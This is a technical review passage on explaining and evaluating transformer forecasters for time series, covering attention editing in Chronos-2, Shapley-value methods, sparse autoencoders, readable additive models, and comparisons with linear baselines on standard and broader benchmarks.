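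In a more precise test, Fore, Inder and colleagues at Amazon (2026, *Pooling Helps, Learned Weighting Hurts In-Context*) edited the attention between series in Chronos-2, a time-series foundation model, without retraining it. They first blocked exchange between series, then allowed it with uniform weights, then with the learned weights shuffled among the other series, and finally with the learned weights in their proper places. The last step tests whether it matters which series gets which weight, as attention heat maps are taken to show.

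Fore and colleagues compared uniform, shuffled and learned attention weights on tide gauges, climate stations and electricity grids, forecasting eight stations at a time with two settings of window and horizon. For the Atlantic tide gauges in the shorter setting, uniform weights cut the error by 5.2% relative to forecasting each gauge alone. Shuffled weights cut it by a further 1.2 percentage points, and the learned placement by a further 8.2. The placement gave no clear gain in seven cases, six with climate stations or electricity grids and one with the Pacific gauges. Uniform weights still reduced the error in all seven, so the series did help one another, but a map of which station mattered would have explained little of the gain, much as in Song and colleagues' road-traffic models. Fore and colleagues can't say why tides are different.

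Their other experiment gave Chronos-2 eight windows from a single station, recorded at different times, so that the model could use earlier stretches as examples. The learned weights raised the error in eight of ten settings, and in four of those the model did worse than if it had ignored the examples. The windows began at arbitrary points in the daily or tidal cycle, but this attention layer only compares patches at the same position in each window, so it could match a morning with an evening. When Fore and colleagues shifted the windows by whole cycles so that they lined up, the learned weights raised the error in only two settings. Making the weights uniform in the first of the model's twelve blocks improved the original forecasts in all ten settings.

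An analyst who shuffled those attention weights would find that the forecasts depend on them, and could fairly call the attention map informative, even though the dependency it shows would be spurious.

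## What do other explanation methods reveal?

Other explanation methods can show how much each input moves a forecast, which an attention map cannot, but they do not show whether a dependency will last. Some divide the forecast among the inputs, and others look for recognisable patterns in the network's internal activity. Some researchers instead build forecasters whose calculations people can read directly.

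### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In forecasting, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the forecast and a base forecast that uses no inputs. Suppose a model's base forecast of electricity demand is 100 megawatts. It forecasts 110 from the temperature alone, 116 from yesterday's demand alone and 120 from both. Temperature adds 10 to the base forecast and 4 to the forecast from yesterday's demand, so its Shapley value is the average, 7. Yesterday's demand adds 16 to the base forecast and 10 to the forecast from temperature, so its value is 13. The two values add up to the full difference of 20.

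With n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(S) is the forecast from those inputs alone. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. In the example, both fractions are ½.

The number of possible sets of inputs doubles with every added input, and most networks cannot run with an input missing. The usual SHAP software therefore tries only a few orderings of the inputs and replaces missing inputs with values drawn from past data. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) report that explaining one week-ahead forecast with 2,184 inputs takes about 4.4 million model runs, with ten orderings, each used forwards and backwards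 with 100 random draws.

Unrealistic inputs are a bigger problem for Shapley values than computing time. If the software draws each missing input independently, it creates windows that never occur, such as a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon. Suppose that demand in two neighbouring hours has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The two values typically differ by about 0.14 in real data, but by about 1.4 when drawn independently. The training data contained no such jumps, so the network's output for these windows can be arbitrary, and the Shapley values average over that output.

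Correlated lags can give surprising values even in a linear model. Take the forecast 5x₁ − 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are demand in the two hours, measured from their averages. If both equal 1, the forecast is 1. Filling in a missing hour with independent draws gives x₁ a value of 5 and x₂ a value of −4, which describes the formula correctly. Filling it in with the value implied by the known hour gives about 0.55 and 0.45, because either hour nearly determines the other. The valve example involved the same choice between describing the model and describing the data. For a neural network, independent draws may not even describe how the model behaves on real windows.

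### Training a forecaster to work with missing inputs

Hertel and colleagues avoid the random draws by training a transformer, SHAPformer, to forecast with inputs missing. It reads one week of hourly data and forecasts the next. Each past day is one group of inputs, and so is each additional series, such as temperature or the day of the week, which gives 13 groups for their load data. To hide a group, they set its attention scores to minus infinity, so the softmax gives it a weight of exactly zero. Training hides each group at random half the time, so the network learns to forecast without it. Thirteen groups have only 8,192 subsets, so the calculation can cover them all. Explaining one load forecast takes 0.6 seconds, compared with about eight minutes for PermutationSHAP, which uses random draws.

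This training also affects what the values mean. A network that minimises squared error with only some inputs visible learns to forecast the average outcome given those inputs. If it receives the valve setting from six minutes ago but not the one from five minutes ago, it learns to use the first as a stand-in for the second, and both settings receive credit. Hertel and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a network that always receives every input may rely on an arbitrary combination of correlated ones. They argue that SHAPformer's explanations are true both to the model and to the data. However, the explanations describe only SHAPformer, so an engineer who already uses another transformer learns little about that model from them.

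The explanations were tested on 120,000 samples generated from a known formula with daily and weekly cycles, a small seasonal effect, holidays, a series that scales the load, and two irrelevant series. Shapley values calculated for the formula itself served as the correct explanations. The table shows the average error in each method's importance scores, which are percentages that add up to 100.

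| Method | Network it explains | Error in importance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | SHAPformer | 1.64 |
| WindowSHAP (random draws for whole groups) | Ordinary transformer | 5.41 |
| PermutationSHAP (random draws for single inputs) | Ordinary transformer | 7.98 |
| KernelSHAP (linear model fitted to random draws) | Ordinary transformer | 11.09 |

SHAPformer came closest to the correct explanations, though it underestimated the seasonal effect. But the comparison favours SHAPformer because the correct explanations account for dependencies between inputs, as its training does. PermutationSHAP could describe the ordinary transformer accurately and still score badly if the transformer had learned to rely on different inputs.

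The same uncertainty affects the results on real load data from a German grid operator. The ordinary transformer and SHAPformer had almost equal errors of 263 and 266 megawatts. SHAPformer's explanations ranked the past load first, while PermutationSHAP ranked the hour and the day of the week above it for the ordinary transformer. Hertel and colleagues conclude that the two networks learned different dependencies, but the random draws could also have produced the difference. Applying PermutationSHAP to SHAPformer would help separate the two causes. SHAPformer's importance scores also varied more than twice as much between training runs as the ordinary transformer's.

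Large pre-trained forecasters can often run with missing inputs without special training, because they accept windows of different lengths and any set of additional series. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Nikoltchovska and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare Chronos-2 with TabPFN-TS, a forecaster adapted from a model for ordinary tables. Their average errors on day-ahead load forecasts were similar (156 and 163 megawatts). Past load received 89% of the importance in Chronos-2 and 87% in TabPFN-TS.

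The two models used a holiday indicator differently, which the forecast errors would not have revealed. The indicator was also switched on for Sundays. TabPFN-TS used it to lower its Sunday forecasts and raise its Monday ones, while Chronos-2 took most of the weekly pattern from the past load.

The explanations can also help trace a mistake. On 7 January 2025, the first working day after a long holiday, Chronos-2 forecast too little electricity demand, and the Shapley values show that the previous day's low load pulled the forecast down. For real data like these, nobody has a correct explanation to compare the Shapley values with, so the researchers judged them by what they knew about electricity demand.

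### Looking for features inside the network

Input attribution does not describe what happens between the inputs and the forecast. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to sort a forecaster's internal activity into separate features. It takes the vector x that one layer produces and converts it into a list of activations f, one for each feature. It then rebuilds the vector as x̂, a sum of learned directions multiplied by their activations. Training minimises

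‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises total activation, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary and try to interpret each feature from the inputs that activate it.

Sparse dictionary learning became popular as a way to interpret language models. Researchers believe these models store more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which they call superposition. If so, a larger dictionary should separate more features, and changing an important feature should change the model's output.

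Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, looked for the same signs in a version of PatchTST with one transformer block instead of three. For each combination of eight data sets and four horizons, Yıldırım trained dictionaries with half as many features as the feed-forward layer has units, the same number, and four times as many. Replacing the layer's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction usually changed the forecast error only slightly. On average, this change differed by 0.214 percentage points between the largest and smallest dictionaries.

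Yıldırım then amplified the ten most active features fivefold. On data scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the forecasts moved by 0.031 on average and by 0.061 at most. Yıldırım concludes that a transformer can compete on these benchmarks without superposition, which would help to explain why linear models do so well on them. According to the abstract, large parts of the biggest dictionaries also stayed inactive, but this was true only on Traffic at the three longer horizons, where 55% to 66% of the features never fired. Everywhere else, at least 93% of them fired.

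The dictionary test may have had little chance of detecting superposition. On Traffic at a horizon of 336 steps, the smallest dictionary averaged 0.3 active features per patch. At least 70% of patches therefore activated no feature and received the same replacement vector, yet the forecast error rose by only 3%. The forecasts seem to depend little on how this layer's activity varies from patch to patch, so a more detailed description of that activity could hardly improve them.

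The small network was also less accurate than the published PatchTST on Traffic, where its error was 5% to 8% higher, and on ETTh2, where it was up to 16% higher. Its error was nearly the same on Weather and Electricity. A larger network might have needed richer features on Traffic and ETTh2.

### Why other studies find features that matter

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, studied Chronos-T5-Large, a much larger model with 710 million parameters that was pre-trained on many kinds of series. Mishra trained dictionaries of 8,192 features at six places in the network, then removed features one at a time from three encoder layers. All 392 removals worsened the model's score for probabilistic forecasts. Mishra takes this as evidence that the model uses every feature tested.

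In the larger of two experiments on the last encoder layer, removing each of 200 features separately raised the error by nearly the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. Removing all 200 together changed the error from 3.59 to 3.58. Mishra compared each single removal with the untouched model, so the 2.37 increase probably comes from using the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which would add the same error whichever feature was removed.

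The evidence is stronger for the middle of the encoder. Removing 64 features there raised the error from 2.61 to 25.32, and the effects of removing single features varied widely. But the individual figures are rough. Removing one feature raised the error by 38.61, more than removing all 64 together, and the experiment used only 256 windows with four sampled forecasts each.

Mishra labelled features by checking which ones responded to known patterns in artificial series. In the middle layer, 1,024 features responded to upward jumps in level and 45 to seasonal cycles, so Mishra concluded that the model relies more on abrupt changes than on repeating patterns. But the number of features with a label does not measure how much they affect the forecast, and about three-quarters of that layer's features have no label.

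In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) found influential features in PatchTST itself. Their autoencoder has one dictionary that all series share and a smaller one for each series. It discourages features from switching on and off between similar neighbouring patches. After the main training, they adjusted it so that PatchTST would make nearly the same forecasts from the rebuilt activity as from the original. It preserved the forecasts better than four standard autoencoders on the three ETT data sets they concentrated on and on Weather.

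Liu and Xie then removed selected features, such as one whose activation tracked the slope of a patch. For each, they also removed a control feature that was active about as often but tracked the pattern less closely. Removing the shared features changed the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing the controls. For features belonging to a single series, the ratio was 3.0 on ETTh1 but only 1.1 and 1.3 on the other two data sets. These ratios don't describe the dictionary as a whole, because Liu and Xie chose features that tracked a pattern well.

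Both studies used PatchTST on some of the same data, so pre-training and the size of Chronos cannot fully explain the different results. The studies also examined different places in the network. Liu and Xie worked with the token vectors that produce the forecast, so any change to them can reach the output. Yıldırım worked inside the feed-forward layer, which information can bypass through the residual connection.

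The autoencoders also differed in scale. On the ETT data, Yıldırım's largest dictionary had 128 features and used fewer than 11 per patch, while Liu and Xie's had 2,048 and used more than 200. Yıldırım reported how far the forecasts moved, whereas Liu and Xie reported the movement relative to a control. A feature that moves a forecast by 0.002 has twice the effect of one that moves it by 0.001, but both effects are negligible in practice, so the two results can both be right.

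Size and pre-training may still matter for Chronos. A model that has to forecast many kinds of series probably needs to store more features than a small one trained on a single data set. No one has yet separated the effects of size and pre-training, because Chronos differs from Yıldırım's network in both.

Recognisable features can also appear in an untrained network. Yıldırım cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found features that looked meaningful in language models with random weights. The same could happen with forecasters. Two rising patches resemble each other before they enter the network, and a random layer preserves much of that resemblance, so an autoencoder can find a "rising" feature even if the forecaster is untrained. In Liu and Xie's examples, two features had correlations of 0.74 and 0.72 with the slope of the patch, but that alone does not show that PatchTST learned to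 detect slopes.

Removing a feature and measuring how the forecast changes is a better test, though an untrained network's forecast would also change. Repeating the analysis on an untrained copy would show how much of the result depends on learning, but Mishra's study doesn't include this comparison. Liu and Xie's method also found features in DLinear, whose weights can be read without an autoencoder.

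### Forecasters built to be readable

The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) includes a layer that gives each input variable a weight, which users can read as its importance. It produces one set of weights for past inputs and another for inputs known in advance, such as holidays. The weights do not show whether a variable raises or lowers the forecast, and how the two sets relate is unclear.

In Hertel and colleagues' artificial data, neither set of TFT weights matched the correct importance scores, and their average error was 8.04 percentage points. The irrelevant series also received some weight. On the real data, the scores varied by more than 5 percentage points between training runs, so two analysts who trained the same model could reach different conclusions about which variables matter.

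The table gives the typical forecast error (root mean squared error) of the TFT and the other models in the same experiments, for load and electricity prices.

| Model | Load (MW) | Price (€/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 553.7 | 40.31 |
| TFT | 390.8 | 34.52 |
| Ordinary transformer | 263.1 | 35.79 |
| SHAPformer | 265.9 | 33.00 |

The TFT did slightly better than the ordinary transformer on prices and much worse on load. Hertel and colleagues attribute part of the gap to large errors before Christmas, when the TFT's design prevented it from using upcoming holidays to forecast the days before them. This limitation comes from the TFT's particular design, not from interpretability in general.

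Additive networks give more detail. A plain additive model learns a separate curve for each input and sums their values, so each input's contribution is visible. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, extended this to time series with a network called GATSM. It learns one set of curves for all time steps and uses attention to decide how much each step counts. Simplified to one attention head, the contribution of variable m at time u to the output at time t is

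aₜᵤ · wₘ · hₘ(xᵤₘ)

where h is the variable's curve, w its output weight and a the attention weight on that time step. These contributions, plus any constant, add up exactly to the output. Unlike in PatchTST, no other path carries information around the attention weights, so they are part of the calculation that the reader sees. The weights themselves depend on all the variables, however, and the sum does not explain why one time step received more weight than another.

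Kim and colleagues compared GATSM with 15 other models on eight data sets, mostly classification and single-value prediction. GATSM had the best average rank but did worse than a transformer on four of the eight. On air quality, it explained 58% of the variance and the transformer 71%. They suggest that the variables in these four data sets interact in ways that additive curves cannot represent. On a small energy data set, GATSM explained 49% of the variance and the transformer 26%, although both results varied widely between runs. An additive form can therefore protect against overfitting when data are scarce, but it can reduce accuracy when the variables interact.

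Barić and Horvatić (2026), in *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems*, stay closer to ordinary regression. Their network, DCIts, forecasts each series one step ahead as a weighted sum of past values:

x̂ₙ = Σ αₙᵢₗ xᵢₗ

Here α is the coefficient on series i at lag l in the forecast of series n. Unlike a linear baseline, the network computes new coefficients for every window. One part determines which series and lags are relevant, and another sets the sign and size of each coefficient.

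Barić and Horvatić tested DCIts on artificial systems with known coefficients. In one, each series depended on its own values three and seven steps earlier, each with a coefficient of 0.5. For the series they report in detail, DCIts recovered 0.499 and 0.501. In a harder system with links between series, it recovered −0.94 for a true value of −1 and −0.71 for −0.714. Its forecast errors were lower than those of IMV-LSTM, an older interpretable network, on seven of eight systems. These results do not show how much accuracy DCIts gives up for readability compared with a modern transformer. The tests were also limited to systems with 20,000 time steps and little noise.

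The coefficients are also easy to misread. If the next value equals x², for example, DCIts can represent this as a coefficient of x multiplied by x, so when x is 2, the coefficient is 2 and the forecast is 4. A reader might conclude that raising x by 1 would add 2 to the forecast, but it would add 5, because the coefficient changes too. Barić and Horvatić train the model several times and keep only the coefficients that stay consistent between runs, but this can still let through a mistake that every run shares.

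### When the explanation is right and the dependency is wrong

As the valve example showed, a faithful explanation shows spurious dependencies as well as real ones. GATSM's air-quality results show how hard the two are to tell apart in real data. The model learned that particle concentration falls once sulphur dioxide or ozone rises above a certain level, although high levels of both usually accompany poor air. It also learned that particle concentration rises in very strong wind, which normally disperses particles. Because the model is additive, it uses these learned relationships directly in its predictions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the results for the gases may come from a lack of training data at high concentrations or from interactions with other variables, and that strong wind may carry yellow dust.

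The curves look equally clear under all of these explanations, but the consequences differ. If the model had too few examples, the curve is a chance fit and may disappear with more data. If another variable is responsible, ozone may be standing in for it. For example, ozone tends to be high in summer, when there is less heating smoke, so the relationship could fail in an unusually smoky summer. If the dust explanation is right, the wind curve describes something real, at least where such dust occurs.

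Domain knowledge raised the doubt about these curves, but it mostly catches dependencies that look implausible, and a six-minute delay in a valve would look reasonable to most engineers. Tests on artificial data with known dependencies, like those of SHAPformer and DCIts, can show whether a method tends to find the right inputs, but not whether a particular dependency in a real series is genuine. Checking that still requires an outside test, as it did for the valve, and an explanation helps by showing which input to test. For the ozone curve, researchers could collect data from smoky summers and check whether the model still forecasts too few particles when ozone is high.

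## Do transformers forecast worse than simple models on new data?

Transformers trained on a single data set often forecast no better than a weighted sum of past values, and the early ones did much worse. But large pre-trained transformers now beat simpler models on average across broad collections of tasks. A model that relies on chance patterns should lose accuracy on later data, so researchers often treat these comparisons as evidence of what transformers learn. The results also depend on the length of the lookback window, the data sets and how researchers set up each model.

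### The linear baseline

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers proposed several transformers for long-horizon forecasting, including Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer, and compared them mainly with older models that feed their own forecasts back in as inputs. Zeng and colleagues suspected that the transformers won largely because they output the whole horizon at once. Their own linear models, including DLinear, also output the whole horizon at once but have far fewer weights. For an input window of 96 steps and a horizon of 720, DLinear has about 140,000 weights, compared with 20.7 million for FEDformer.

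The table gives the mean squared errors of DLinear and FEDformer, which was usually the most accurate of the five transformers they tested.

| Data set | DLinear, 96 steps ahead | FEDformer, 96 steps ahead | DLinear, 720 steps ahead | FEDformer, 720 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.203 | 0.246 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.466 | 0.626 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.323 | 0.403 |
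| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.643 | 1.195 |
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.472 | 0.506 |
| ETTh2 | 0.289 | 0.346 | 0.605 | 0.463 |

DLinear was one of three linear variants. Across nine data sets, the best of the three beat the best transformer by at least 20% in 21 of 36 comparisons. Choosing the best variant after seeing the test errors favours the linear models, and DLinear by itself did worse than FEDformer on ETTh2 when forecasting 720 steps ahead.

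The linear models also used 336 past steps as input, while the transformers used 96. Zeng and colleagues chose these lengths because linear models underfit short windows and transformers tend to overfit long ones. In a separate test on ETTh1, a linear model given only 96 steps had slightly higher errors than FEDformer at every horizon, such as 0.400 against 0.376 at the 96-step horizon. On exchange rates, it kept most of its lead. So on some data sets, part of the linear models' advantage came from their ability to use a longer past.

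The transformers of the time did not benefit from longer input windows. Zeng and colleagues varied the window from 24 to 720 steps on the Electricity and Traffic datasets. The linear models' errors fell sharply as the window grew, while the transformers' errors stayed level or rose. A longer window contains everything in the shorter one, so a model that ignored useless inputs would not get worse. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the transformers were fitting noise in the extra steps. More training data did not seem to help, since two of the transformers usually forecast Traffic slightly better when trained on one year of it than on the full training set.

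Other tests suggest that these transformers used little of the window beyond its regular cycles. When FEDformer received a window that ended 96 steps earlier, its error at a horizon of 720 rose by only 6% on Electricity and 2% on Traffic. Exchange rates are so close to a random walk that the latest value is nearly all that matters, yet shuffling the values within each window left the transformers' errors almost unchanged, while the linear model's error rose by 27% on average. At a horizon of 96, the linear model's error on shuffled windows (0.133) was still lower than FEDformer's on ordered ones (0.161). On ETTh1, which has a clear daily cycle, shuffling raised FEDformer's error by 73%, so FEDformer did use order when the pattern was strong.

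### Replies from transformer researchers

Nie and colleagues replied in late 2022 with PatchTST, and iTransformer followed. *Are Self-Attentions Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* presents a forecaster closer to the critics' position. It drops self-attention, in which the tokens of one sequence attend to each other, and keeps only cross-attention, in which one set of tokens attends to another. *A Closer Look at Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* reports that simpler transformers consistently beat more complex ones on the common benchmarks.

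In *Seeking SOTA*, Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) compare these models with a plain autoregression, a method they date to 1951 that forecasts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. The table gives the squared error averaged over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. LLM4TS is a forecaster adapted from a pre-trained language model.

| Model | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
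| Autoregression | 0.396 | 0.340 | 0.357 | 0.255 |
| DLinear, original results | 0.423 | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.267 |
| DLinear, re-run in a later paper | 0.461 | 0.563 | 0.404 | 0.354 |
| PatchTST, from the same later paper | 0.507 | 0.391 | 0.402 | 0.290 |
| iTransformer, from the same later paper | 0.454 | 0.383 | 0.410 | 0.288 |
| LLM4TS | 0.404 | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.251 |

In the later paper, PatchTST clearly beat DLinear on ETTh2 and ETTm2, tied on ETTm1 and lost on ETTh1. The autoregression beat both on all four datasets. LLM4TS beat the autoregression on three, but by no more than 4%.

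Saqur and colleagues copied most of these rows from other papers, so the models did not all run under the same conditions. DLinear's error on ETTh2 is 31% higher in the re-run than in the original, which is larger than most of the differences between models. PatchTST's error on ETTh1 at 96 steps is 0.460 in the later paper but 0.383 in Liang and colleagues' attention experiments. The table is good evidence that an old linear method is competitive on these data, but it does not reliably show which model is best.

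### Two theoretical accounts

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, study a series that follows a stable autoregression:

xₜ₊₁ = β₁xₜ + … + βₚxₜ₋ₚ₊₁ + noise

The noise is independent from step to step and has variance σ². The best possible forecast is the weighted sum without the noise, and its expected squared error is σ². No model can beat that, and the attention layer's error is strictly higher than σ² for any finite window.

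A simplified transformer, with the softmax removed from attention, takes overlapping runs of p + 1 values as input. Its forecast is a weighted sum of the last p values, but it computes the weights from averages over the window, such as the average product of neighbouring values. The correct weights are the same for every window, but these averages vary by chance from window to window, so the model's weights vary too. The forecast therefore depends on chance variation that has no bearing on the next value.

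As the window grows, the averages vary less, and for a long window of n steps the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Adding layers also reduces the error, but never below σ².

Zhou and colleagues also prove that if the model feeds its forecasts back in as inputs, the forecasts collapse to the mean exponentially fast. The collapse itself is not a defect, because the best forecast does the same. With p = 1 and β = 0.9, the best forecast ten steps ahead is 0.35 times the current value. However, attention has a larger error than the linear forecaster at every horizon.

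The proof leaves out the softmax, the feed-forward layers and output layers like PatchTST's, which could represent the weighted sum directly. It also assumes that the coefficients never change. If β differed from one series to the next, as it does in the data that pre-trained forecasters are used on, no single weighted sum would be best for every series, and weights that adapt to the window could help.

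Ke, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Curse of Attention*, instead attribute the problem to training. Their network adds up the outputs of many small units. Each unit takes a softmax average of the values in the window, scoring each value xᵢ as the product of xᵢ, the latest value and a trained weight w, and multiplies the average by an output weight a. The researchers show that gradient descent pushes w in the direction of a, so a unit with a = −1 ends up with a negative w and gives the latest value very little weight.

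A network with two units shows the effect. One unit has a and w both equal to 1, and the other has both equal to −1. The network outputs 0.54 for the window (1, 2) and 2.11 for the window (−1, 2). Both windows end in 2, so if only the latest value matters, the two forecasts should be equal, as they would be with a linear model of the latest value. Ke and colleagues argue that this problem arises when earlier values and the latest value have opposite signs, and that neither more data nor a larger network removes it.

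Ke and colleagues' proof covers a network so wide that its training behaves almost like that of a linear model. The network takes one number per time step and has no patches and no separate query, key and value matrices. The data come from a linear state-space model, in which a hidden state evolves by a fixed rule and produces the observations. Zhou and colleagues criticise the proof for relying on synthetic assumptions and for lacking a general lower bound on the error. Ke and colleagues call the effect the root cause of transformers' poor forecasts, but a proof about such a simplified network can't support that claim. Ilbert and colleagues' transformer, for example, recovered a linear rule once they changed the training method.

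### The standard benchmarks

Both accounts concern data that suit a linear forecaster, and critics argue that the standard long-horizon benchmarks resemble such data. Since Informer appeared in 2021, most papers have used the same nine data sets. Four are the ETT sets, which cover the same two years at hourly and 15-minute intervals. Saqur and colleagues point out that strong daily, weekly or yearly cycles dominate most of the nine and continue unchanged into the test period. A fixed weighted sum can capture such a cycle, so adaptive weights have little advantage on these data. Saqur and colleagues want benchmarks with sudden breaks and changing volatility, and classical baselines in every paper.

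Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) argue in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* that the benchmark now shapes the research. Papers compare models at the same four horizons and claim progress from differences as small as 0.003 in squared error. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto cite Brigato and colleagues, who found that no model is the most accurate on every data set and horizon.

The test data are public and never change, so researchers can also tune to them unintentionally. Suppose someone tries twenty equally good versions of a model, and the measured error of each varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.005. The lowest of the twenty errors will be about 0.009 below the average. This apparent gain is three times the difference Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto mention, and it would vanish on new data.

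### Pre-trained models on a broader benchmark

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) assembled a much wider test, *fev-bench*, which they have since updated. It has 100 tasks from 96 data sets in seven domains, including energy, retail, health and economics. In 46 tasks, models can also use related variables such as prices or weather. All eight authors worked at Amazon, and seven of them co-wrote the paper that introduced Amazon's Chronos-2, the model that leads the ranking.

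The skill score compares a model's error with that of a seasonal rule, which repeats the value from one season earlier. A score of 30% means the model's error is 30% lower, as a geometric average over the tasks. The table gives scores for single-value forecasts and for probabilistic forecasts, which predict a range of possible values.

| Model | Type | Skill, single values | Skill, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
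| Chronos-2 | Pre-trained transformer | 35.5% | 47.3% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pre-trained transformer | 30.2% | 42.2% |
| TiRex | Pre-trained recurrent network | 30.0% | 42.6% |
| Chronos-Bolt | Pre-trained transformer | 26.5% | 38.9% |
| CatBoost | Decision trees, trained on each task | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| TFT | Neural network with attention, trained on each task | 20.5% | 32.2% |
| PatchTST | Transformer, trained on each task | 18.4% | 30.1% |
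| Statistical ensemble | Classical methods, fitted to each series | 16.4% | 20.7% |
| AutoARIMA | Classical method, fitted to each series | 11.6% | 21.3% |

For single values, Chronos-2's error was about 23% lower than the statistical ensemble's, 21% lower than PatchTST's and 15% lower than CatBoost's. PatchTST beat the classical methods but did worse than decision trees on single values. Chronos-2's results are strong evidence that simple models no longer win in general, but they don't settle the original dispute, because DLinear is not among the 21 models.

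The lead seems to come more from pre-training than from attention, since TiRex, which has no attention, does about as well as TimesFM-2.5. Chronos-2 also benefits from related variables. On the 42 tasks where these change over time, using them raised its skill at forecasting ranges from 40.9% to 47.0%. Forecasting several target series together raised it only from 54.4% to 55.0% on 35 tasks.

Pre-training may reduce one kind of spurious dependency. A model that forecasts a new series without further training can't have fitted the noise in that series' past, although it can carry over patterns from other data that don't apply. Saqur and colleagues compare these models to Stein's paradox, a statistical result about estimating three or more quantities at once. Pulling every estimate towards a common value lowers the total squared error, even if the quantities are unrelated, but it can make the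 estimate for an unusual quantity worse. Similarly, a model with the best average accuracy over many series may still forecast worse than a specialised model on the one series that someone needs.

Pre-trained models may also have been trained on the test data. Shchur and colleagues ask contributors to report any task whose data they used in training, and replace the model's score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, another Amazon model. Contributors reported no overlap for Chronos-2, overlap on 10 tasks for TimesFM-2.5 and overlap on 28 for Moirai-2.0. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the 10 tasks with reported overlap for any remaining model, the ranking did not change.

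That check works only if the reports are accurate. The rules also don't treat training on the same series at a different frequency as leakage, so a model trained on hourly electricity data could pass the check when it forecasts the daily totals. Shchur and colleagues consider self-reporting the only practical option for a public benchmark. Keeping the test data secret or collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist would solve the problem, but both make it harder for researchers to see where a model fails.

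### Variation between runs

Average scores also don't show how much a model's results vary with its starting weights and the way the data are split. *Unveiling the limitations of transformer models in time series forecasting* (2026), by researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, examines this variation. The transformers generally forecast worse than the linear models of Zeng and colleagues, and with significantly more variation.

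This variation can reverse a comparison. Suppose two models differ by 0.003 in their true average error, and each training run adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.005. If researchers train each model once, the worse model will have the lower measured error about 34% of the time. If they average five runs of each, that falls to about 17%.

Some of the variation in error across splits occurs because some test periods are harder to forecast, which affects linear models too. Variation across starting weights is better evidence of what the models learned, because the data stay the same. If copies of a transformer that differ only in their starting weights have different errors on new data, at least some of them learned patterns that did not hold there or missed patterns that did.

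### Corrupted inputs

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasters on six data sets after corrupting the past values and leaving the future ones unchanged. They used four kinds of fault:

- a brief shock to a series, with its timing distorted
- a shock to several series that breaks their usual leads, lags and signs
- a change in trend, cycle and volatility near the end of the window, with blocks of missing values
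- a faulty sensor whose error spreads to other series

They placed most faults in the part of the window that seemed to matter most to the forecast, and used five levels of severity. The first two kinds of fault raised every model's median error by 18% or less and barely changed the ranking. The regime change and the spreading sensor fault raised the median error of most models by thousands of percent. The table gives the average squared error over all four kinds.

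| Model | Clean inputs | Corrupted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.733 | 0.780 |
| N-BEATS (feed-forward network) | 0.449 | 21.6 |
| DLinear | 0.562 | 66.9 |
| PatchTST | 0.551 | 86.6 |
| Repeat the last value | 1.238 | 129.5 |
| TimesFM (pre-trained) | 0.516 | 162.7 |
| Chronos (pre-trained) | 0.613 | 165.6 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that accurate models tend to be fragile, and that pre-trained models are the extreme case. The models' rankings by accuracy on clean data and by robustness had a correlation of −0.54. But the robustness measure divides the increase in error by the error on clean data. If two models both have an error of 50 on corrupted inputs, and errors of 0.5 and 1 on clean ones, their errors rise by 9,900% and 4,900%. The more accurate model looks less robust, even though both do equally badly on corrupted inputs. The pre-trained models also had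 the largest absolute increases in error, so their fragility is real in this test, but only TimesFM was near the top on clean inputs, and Chronos came eleventh.

The faults were also large. Corruption raised the squared error of the rule that repeats the last value from 1.2 to 129.5, so it must have moved that value by about 11 units on average, compared with the rule's ordinary error of about 1 unit. An LSTM's internal activations are bounded, so its forecasts cannot follow an input that far. This limits the damage here, but it would also stop the LSTM from following a real change of that size.

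The test rewards models that ignore recent evidence, because the future in the test data always continues as if the fault had not happened. In the town that replaced electric heating with air conditioning, a good forecaster should respond to the new pattern, but this test would count that response as a failure. It measures how strongly a forecast follows the latest values, which is useful if sensors often break, but it does not show whether that dependence is spurious.

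The broken links between series are more relevant. They raised iTransformer's median error by only 2%, although that model is designed to relate series to one another. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that such models make little use of which series leads which. The support is weak because the shocks may have been too small to matter. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they constructed the faults instead of collecting them from real incidents, and four of their six data sets are again the ETT sets.

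### From forecast error to dependencies

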